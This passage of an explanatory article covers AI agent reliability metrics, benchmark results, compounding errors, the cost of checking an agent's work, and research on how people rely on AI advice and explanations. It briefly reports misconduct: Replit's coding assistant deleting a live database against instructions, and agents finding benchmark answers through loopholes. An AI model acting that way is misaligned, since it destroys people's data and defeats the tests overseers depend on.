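| Consistency | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
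| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
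| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks with a violation |

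An expense agent could reach the right total every time and still score poorly on the other consistency metrics. If it opens the bank statement first on Monday and the receipts first on Tuesday, the finance office will find the agent's work harder to audit. If the same claim costs fifty times as much to process on one day as on another, the employer can't budget for it. But a brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose.

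The robustness metrics correspond to ordinary events at work, such as the bank's website timing out, a hotel chain changing the date format on its bills, or the employee typing "claim back Lisbon" instead of "file my expenses for the Lisbon trip". Each score is the agent's accuracy under such conditions divided by its normal accuracy, so a weak agent that is equally weak under bad conditions scores 1.

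An agent's predictability depends on the confidence it reports. Calibration measures how well that confidence matches the agent's accuracy, so that, for example, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score reflects both.

Safety here means limiting the damage from mistakes in ordinary work. One measure, compliance, counts broken rules even when no harm follows, as when an airline's agent skips an identity check and the caller turns out to be the account holder. Another, harm severity, weights a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall safety score by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits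 a low-severity violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, while one that does something disastrous in 2% of tasks scores 0.98. Because these scores are so close, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and advise treating it as a separate limit.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk where the models change bookings and issue refunds. They included only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran every task five times and also tried reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats. Where they could, they turned off the setting that makes a model's output random, but results still varied between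 runs.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The final version of the study closed loopholes that had let agents find GAIA's answers, for instance in a file stored next to the task or on websites that host copies of the test.

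The agents' accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap between accuracy and reliability. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and even the weakest agent's robustness was 0.84, so a third of the score had little room to rise. An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing the same tasks every time. This is presumably why the least accurate agent scored 0.80 on that measure, higher than most of the others.

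Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools but not always with reworded instructions. Calibration clearly improved in newer models, but discrimination improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA, so a newer agent's confidence might roughly match how often it was right without showing which answers were wrong. Newer models also broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

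The study covers only two benchmarks, uses one set of supporting software for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety. One could also object that a capable enough agent would be reliable automatically, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but say that current agents are far from it. In *New Paper*, a post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that for high-stakes unsupervised work, separate measures of reliability would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They expect each tenfold cut in errors to be about as hard as the one before.

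Results for later models give the objection some support. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. Astra solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. That is 87.2% accuracy and, by the formula above, a consistency of 0.97, so Astra behaved much like the steady agent. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol scored similarly on its first run and solved 24 problems at least once, but it solved only 16 in all three runs.

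Other recent tests found larger gaps. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building parts of video games. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts and Gemini 3 Flash on 51.6%. When an agent had to succeed in all five attempts, Fable's rate fell to 39.4% and Gemini's to 34.5%. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran agents three times on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and passed 78.2% of the tasks every time. It would have passed 85.5% every time if it had always failed the same tasks, and only about 63% if its failures had fallen at random, so its result was closer to the first case. Even so, it passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds while the results of 30 tasks changed between them, which a buyer could not have seen from the totals.

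### How errors add up

An expense claim with forty receipts takes dozens of steps. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time and failures are independent, it will complete a 50-step claim about 60% of the time (0.99^50). To get 95% of such claims right, it would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps. This probably helps explain why agents that handle single clicks well fully completed so few of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

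Multiplying the rates in this way gives only a rough estimate, because errors are seldom independent. If all the failures fall on the 1% of claims with unreadable receipts, 99% of claims have no errors, but if no claim has more than one failure, only 50% are error-free. Agents can also correct their own errors. An agent that corrects half of them effectively succeeds at 99.5% of steps and completes 78% of claims.

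Long tasks can also go wrong when one error becomes the basis for the next. Rabanser and colleagues describe Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 became argumentative and declared its love for users in long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The employee can similarly keep errors from building on each other by checking the list of amounts before the agent fills in the form. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the first ten all succeed about 90% of the time, and an error found at that point means redoing ten steps instead of fifty.

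### Can engineers build reliability around the model?

Engineers have long built dependable systems from undependable parts, so it may not matter much that a model varies from run to run. The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools and instructions, retries failed steps and can block forbidden actions. On this view, people should judge the whole system, and a good scaffold can make up for an unreliable model.

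The scaffold around a model matters. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on rerunning the code behind published research. With the same settings, GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks in one scaffold and 94.9% in another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its permissions like an untrusted program's. An expense agent without permission to make payments can't make a wrong payment, however erratic its model is.

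Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes a case in which an automated test of an agent's final answer missed three errors. A clinical reviewer had asked the agent for hospital readmission rates among heart-failure patients on one type of Medicare plan since January 2024. The agent returned a plausible number, but it had included patients on another plan, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started a year too early. The reviewer caught the errors. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, concludes that engineers should test every stage, including the definitions that the agent relies on.

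However, a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. In the scaffold where GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them. Pan and colleagues argue that test results lose their value when a company changes the model, the instructions or the tools, and that the company should then retest the affected parts. Nadgir and colleagues compared scaffolds on accuracy. They also measured consistency, and the most accurate agent was the most consistent, but they did this with only five agents in a single scaffold, which can't show whether a better scaffold makes an agent more consistent.

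Extra AI checks also catch fewer errors than they would if the checkers' mistakes were independent. Two independent checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4%, but two that miss exactly the same errors would still miss 20%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A checker that always gives the same verdict may still be wrong. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used AI models to grade AI-written research papers. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of papers the same overall grade in all four runs, against 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, but for this reason the researchers still compared its judgements with those of human experts.

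Engineering therefore seems most promising where a program can check the result, for instance by comparing claimed amounts with the card statement. No program can tell from a receipt whether a dinner was private, so the system still depends on the model or the employee to judge that.

### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when

failure rate × cost of a failure × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check.

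Suppose the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a wrong claim costs $200 to sort out, and the employee would spot 80% of the errors. A check then saves 0.05 × $200 × 0.8 = $8 on average. If the employee's time costs $40 an hour, a six-minute check costs $4 and is worth making, but a 15-minute check costs $10, which is more than it saves.

The rule also determines how reliable the agent has to be. If a check costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, and a failure costs $200, checking saves money only when the failure rate is above $4 ÷ ($200 × 0.8), or 2.5%. An agent that gets at least 97.5% of claims right can file them unchecked. If a failure costs $20,000, the threshold is 0.025%, and the agent has to be right 99.975% of the time. This is within the range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give for high-stakes work. The rule also fits their view that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be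 useful to somebody who reviews its work but unacceptable on its own.

Consistency saves money even when accuracy is equal. An employee who uses the steady agent and knows its weak spots needs to check only two of the ten types of claim, which costs $8. With the erratic agent, the employee needs ten checks, which cost $40, to catch the same number of errors on average.

An agent that passes the test is worth using only if it also saves more than $6 worth of time on each claim. At the 5% failure rate, the check costs $4 per claim, and the one error in five that the employee still misses costs another $2 per claim on average. If the agent saves less than that, the employee would do better to fill in the form.

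The rule uses averages, which suit losses that are small and repairable. A 5% chance of losing $200 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both average $10, but losing $1 million could close a small firm. Some harm can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live company database despite instructions not to. A person should approve actions like these beforehand, or the agent should have no permission to take them, whatever the average loss.

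The person who decides whether to check an AI's work may not be the one harmed by a failure, so a company that considers only its own losses will check too little. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund until a tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

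The failure rate itself is often the hardest number to obtain. After 20 correct claims in a row, a true failure rate as high as 14% is still plausible by the usual 95% standard, and it takes about 60 in a row to rule out 5%. Rates can also change. In the study of impossible engineering problems, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its results varied more than the first three runs had shown.

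*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends running more tests where mistakes would do more harm, and setting a minimum for each metric before testing begins so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result. An individual employee can't run such a programme but can check nearly everything at first and less later. Besides catching mistakes, the early checks show how often the agent fails and on which claims.

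## Do people rely on an AI when they should?

An employee who checks the expense agent's work will sometimes disagree with it and must decide whose answer to use. Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people in experiments often can't do this. People have usually done better with an AI's advice than without it, but on average they have done worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

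### Measuring appropriate reliance

Many researchers measure trust with questionnaires, which ask people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." But trust is only a loose guide to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what people did.

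Researchers can also count how often people follow an AI's advice. This measures reliance itself, but it doesn't show whether people were right to rely on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to determine whether they were. It identified three competing views of what appropriate reliance is. Twenty of the experiments tested novices.

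One common method counts separately how often people end up with the AI's answer when it is right and how often they avoid it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that someone who accepts a correct answer may already have reached it alone, in which case the AI changed nothing. In their method, people answer first, then see the AI's answer and may change their own. Schemmer and colleagues ignore the cases in which the two first answers agree and calculate two measures from the rest:

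- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose the employee and an AI both judge, for each of 100 purchases, whether company rules allow it on an expense claim. The employee answers first, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision.

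| Whose first answer was right | Purchases | Employee's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the employee | 10 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 |

Alone, the employee would get 70 right and the AI 80. If the employee always knew whose answer to choose, they would get 90. They switched in 12 of the 20 cases in which only the AI was right, so their relative AI reliance is 60%. They held firm in 7 of the 10 cases in which only they were right, so their relative self-reliance is 70%. They end up with 79 right, nine more than they would get alone and one fewer than the AI. To beat the AI, the employee has to get more purchases right by holding firm than they get wrong by failing to switch, and here they got 7 right and 8 wrong.

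Simpler counts would make the employee's reliance on the AI look better. The employee's final answer matches the AI's in 72 of the 80 cases (90%) in which the AI was right, but in 60 of those cases the employee already had the right answer. The number of switches is also uninformative. This employee switched in 15 of the 30 disagreements, 12 times rightly and 3 times wrongly. A colleague who also switched 15 times, but rightly in only 8 of them, would finish with 71 correct answers.

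Researchers need both measures because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people switch to correct advice more often than another style of explanation did. But people who saw examples were more likely to abandon their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

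Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them, and nobody learned how accurate it was. People who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to correct advice 30% of the time, and kept their own correct answers 72% of the time when the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This seems doubtful, because people gave up their correct answers the other 28% of the time, so they changed their minds almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy barely changed, from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

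Other experiments have found more over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people who saw no explanations overrode wrong advice only 40% of the time.

### How well could a person do?

Schemmer and colleagues' measures count every switch to a wrong answer as an error, even when switching was a sensible choice. Suppose the employee knows only that the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. The best policy is to follow it every time, even though it will be wrong in 10 of the 30. The employee would score 80, the highest expected score with that knowledge, but their relative self-reliance would be zero.

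Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker instead. This imaginary person sees the case and both first answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the one with the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues use four scores:

- The *baseline* (R₀) is the score from always following the better party, which is 80 in the example.
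- The *benchmark* (R) is the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- The *actual score* (B) is what the person achieved, 79 in the example.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* (Rₘ) is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did.

The benchmark depends on what information the decision-maker has. Suppose that 15 of the 30 disagreements concern printed receipts, of which the AI gets 14 right, and 15 concern handwritten ones, of which it gets only 6 right. The ideal decision-maker knows these rates but can't tell which receipts the AI got wrong. So they follow the AI on every printed receipt and the employee on every handwritten one, and get 60 + 14 + 9 = 83 right. Reaching the 90 in the earlier calculation would require knowing the answers.

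Guo and colleagues then divide what the person lost into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

The employee followed the AI in 15 of the 30 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker would. Rₘ is therefore also 83, and the reliance loss is zero. All of the four-point shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes to 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33. A total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline. A colleague who followed the AI in all 30 disagreements would score 80, with a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss.

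The two problems need different remedies. The colleague needs to know that the AI is often, or at least sometimes, wrong about handwriting. Telling the first employee to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, wouldn't help, because they already follow it the right number of times.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker using both their opinions and the AI's could hardly have beaten the AI alone. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further gain, which Bansal and colleagues blamed on over-reliance. Guo and colleagues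 found that people did follow the AI too often but lost little by it, and that they lost far more by following it on the wrong questions.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when no two cases are alike, as with reviews or exam questions, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right across identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate upper and lower bounds for it.

### How teams have done

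*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the older evidence, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used AI that sorts or predicts rather than generating text. The results are in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. People with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The first figure is relevant to a hospital that must by law leave diagnosis to a doctor, and the second to one that could let the software decide.

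Synergy, a joint result better than either party's own, depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the teams beat the people by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the teams fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

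Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Habit may also be part of the explanation, since the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. An employee who favors their own opinion might accept the AI's answer half the time when only the AI is right, but keep their own answer nine times in ten when only they are right. On the 100 purchases above, they would score 60 + 10 + 9 = 79, one less than the AI. If instead only the employee were right on 20 purchases and only the AI on 10, the same employee would score 60 + 5 + 18 = 83, three more than they would alone.

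The type of task also mattered. Teams did 0.27 worse when they chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain was uncertain because it was based on only 34 results.

Those experiments are now dated, and the same researchers have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes how AI agents find new papers, read them and extract the results. On 26 October 2026 the new meta-analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with an AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Without the experiments the researchers flagged as outliers, the shortfall was 0.20.

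The shortfall is less certain than the gain over people alone, because only 54 experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems tested are probably well behind current ones. Newer systems might give better advice, but they also raise the standard a team has to beat. Teams that divided a task between the person and the AI did better, although this is only a correlation.

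Another option is to spare people the decision of whether to believe the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-check 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and sent the 280 sentences it was least confident about to several people, who decided by majority. On those sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. The method works only if the AI's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong.

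### Does learning the right answers help?

The employee who checks the agent's figures against the card statement soon learns where the agent makes mistakes, but participants in experiments seldom get that chance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (telling people the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the papers gave outcome feedback in any condition.

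Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. In the table, a positive number means the team beat the better party, and the range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Results compared | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only those where the AI explained its answers | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

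The clearest finding is that people did badly when they got explanations without feedback. With both, people and AI together seem to have done better than either alone, but that estimate comes from only 24 results and its range includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answer was right.

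None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else about the ten papers could explain the result. But the effects kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other factors in the 2024 meta-analysis, one at a time. They also note that most papers report an average over the whole session, which could hide improvement towards the end.

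*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported experiments that varied feedback. In the largest, 420 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then got advice on five of them. About half of the students discussed each of the five with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong one with others. A random half of the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer that students were, on average, 95% sure of.

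| Share of students who gave up their correct answer | After four correct arguments | After four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The model's record made a large difference only when people received feedback. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. This pattern supports Berger and colleagues' view that people need to see results before they can adjust.

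But feedback didn't always protect people from errors. Students who had seen the model get four out of four answers right were the most likely to accept a wrong one. Their reliance was reasonable, and it shows why discrimination matters. Feedback had taught them how much to rely on the model, but not how to spot a wrong answer. They had little chance to learn that, because the model's first four answers were all right or all wrong, which left no pattern to notice. An employee who learns from the card statement that the agent fails on handwriting has more useful information.

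Jones and colleagues also doubt that people often get such feedback outside the laboratory. Someone who takes an AI's advice about a career or an investment may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice caused it.

### Trivia players and their AI teammates

People did much better in two trivia tournaments reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which had 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Before each round, each human team picked two agents as teammates, at first knowing only their nicknames. Over 24 games, the players had to make two kinds of decision about reliance.

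Teams had to decide whether to let an agent act without supervision. In part of each game, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the whole team lost points and could no longer answer that question. In one game, after a few words about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it for the rest of the game. Agents were wrong in 29.4% of their interruptions and people in 20.0%.

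Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams won 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have gained them, but timed only 9% of their muting decisions perfectly. In 73% of cases they muted an agent too late, after it had probably lost them points, and in 18% they muted it too early, by about ten questions in a round of twenty. The 9% figure is harsh because perfect timing required knowing in advance which questions each agent would get wrong, whereas Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker would know only the odds.

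The players' other decision was whether to accept an answer after seeing it. The team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the two agents' answers with their explanations and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The team's first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have got by always picking the better of its two agents' answers. Teams missed the chance to adopt a correct answer from an agent only 3.9% of the time, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time.

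At least one party had the right answer at the start in 81.2% of cases, so the teams did slightly better than they could have by always choosing the best initial answer. In 5.5% of the cases where nobody was right at first, the players worked out the correct answer through discussion. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave these cases out because nobody relied on anyone's initial answer.

The agents' stated confidence was of little use when they disagreed with players, because choosing the answer with the higher confidence was right about as often as a coin toss. Players seldom relied on it, and most of their changes of mind came after the two agents agreed. Agreement is a sensible cue, but it can mislead. When one agent shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams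 gave up their own correct answers more than 10% of the time.

The agents in these tournaments were better than the average player, so based on the 2024 meta-analysis, one would have expected a loss. Several things may explain the difference. The players were experts who wanted to win, and the organisers wrote questions to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI, which gives a team more to gain from choosing well. Teams also had time to learn. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues didn't vary any of these conditions separately, so they can't say how much each contributed. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a quiz may have little in common with tasks like legal review.

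### Decisions without a right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that researchers have stretched this approach too far. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the measures above, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed it, but this doesn't settle whether the decision was good.

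Benk and Sokol object that matching trust to an AI's trustworthiness makes sense only if somebody knows the right answer. Which path is shorter has a correct answer, but nobody at the fork could have known which one would end without an injury. This matching also needs a fixed standard, and an AI can change what its user wants. If an app persuaded the hiker that only speed mattered, its advice would then seem better. Finally, the approach takes the options for granted, when relying on the AI was just one way of dealing with the uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or phoned someone who knew the area.

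Decision theory distinguishes small-world problems, in which people know the options and possible outcomes, from large-world problems, in which they don't. Most of the experiments described above use small-world problems, such as judging whether a review is fake or a bird is a warbler. But many people now ask AI systems personal and moral questions, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes may have no single correct answer. The paper also notes that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

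One reply is that crude measures cause the problem and a better formal benchmark would solve it. Guo and colleagues' method can use any payoff, not just whether an answer is right, so researchers could give points for shelter and safety as well as for a short walk. An ideal decision-maker who cared about staying dry might well reject the app's advice, and a hiker who followed it would then lose points.

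Benk and Sokol answer that the method works well only once somebody has defined the problem. Someone still has to list the options, the possible outcomes and their value to the hiker, and in large-world problems that is most of the work. The reply seems to deal with part of their example, because app designers who know that hikers care about storms can include storms in the payoff. But a benchmark cannot account for options that nobody has listed, and it cannot determine which preferences should count if the conversation itself has changed them.

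Benk and Sokol accept that matching trust to trustworthiness is useful for well-defined problems. Most of an expense claim is well defined, because company rules determine which purchases the employee can claim. For other problems they would judge the process, including whether the person framed the decision in a way that reflected their goals and chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success. If the employee asked an AI whether to accept a job abroad, researchers could not count correct and incorrect switches, but they might look at whether the AI helped the employee see that they could also ask for a six-month trial.

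## Do explanations help people judge an AI's answers?

When an employee doubts one of the expense agent's figures, the agent's explanation helps if it lets them check the figure faster than they could work it out again. Most explanations that researchers have tested don't do this. They tend to make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

### Why researchers expected explanations to help

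When an AI gives an answer without explaining it, a user who can't judge the case has to go by the AI's general reputation. Explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of AI output, set out to improve on this. Suppose the agent marks a dinner as private because it took place on a Sunday. An employee who remembers meeting a client that Sunday can see that the reason is bad and overrule the agent. If people used explanations this way, they would accept more of an AI's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

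In early experiments, people did better with explained advice from an AI than they did alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI did better still without them. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. When an AI is that much better than people, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them judge its answers.

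### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to an LSAT question.

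On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. The other tasks showed the same pattern, with no significant gain from explanations. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy.

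Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's errors on these reviews, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

Teams without explanations did just as well as teams with them in this experiment, even though everyone learned after each case whether they had been right. That might be surprising, since Berger and colleagues found that explanations seem to help when people get such feedback.

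People still liked the explanations. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw one version of the explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that chose its design by user ratings would therefore keep the explanations, even though they didn't improve accuracy.

More recent experiments have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, with advice from a language model that was correct for 75% of the cars. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice at about the same rate with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

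Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications. They followed correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The whole effect came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. Agreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right, because the researchers had selected the cars so that it was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they were hardly independent. People who saw everything got 66.9% of the cars right, up from 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict, but they would have got 75% by always following the AI.

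The type of explanation makes some difference. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Written reasoning made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong and less likely to when it was right, while highlighting did neither. When the AI was wrong, the trained tutors made mistakes 66% of the time if they saw only its verdict, 75% if they also saw its reasoning and 65% if they saw highlights. Even without any AI, they were wrong on these cases 52% of the time. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate overall, and both raised the average time per case from six or seven seconds to between ten and thirteen.

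Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 journal studies and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance, even when they make a system more acceptable. Their review excluded conference papers, including the study by Bansal and colleagues, so it is partly separate evidence. They add that explanations that are too technical or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people trusted persuasively explained wrong answers nearly as much as right ones.

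### When checking costs less than doing the task

People may have good reason to ignore explanations. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh up, often without noticing, whether to accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

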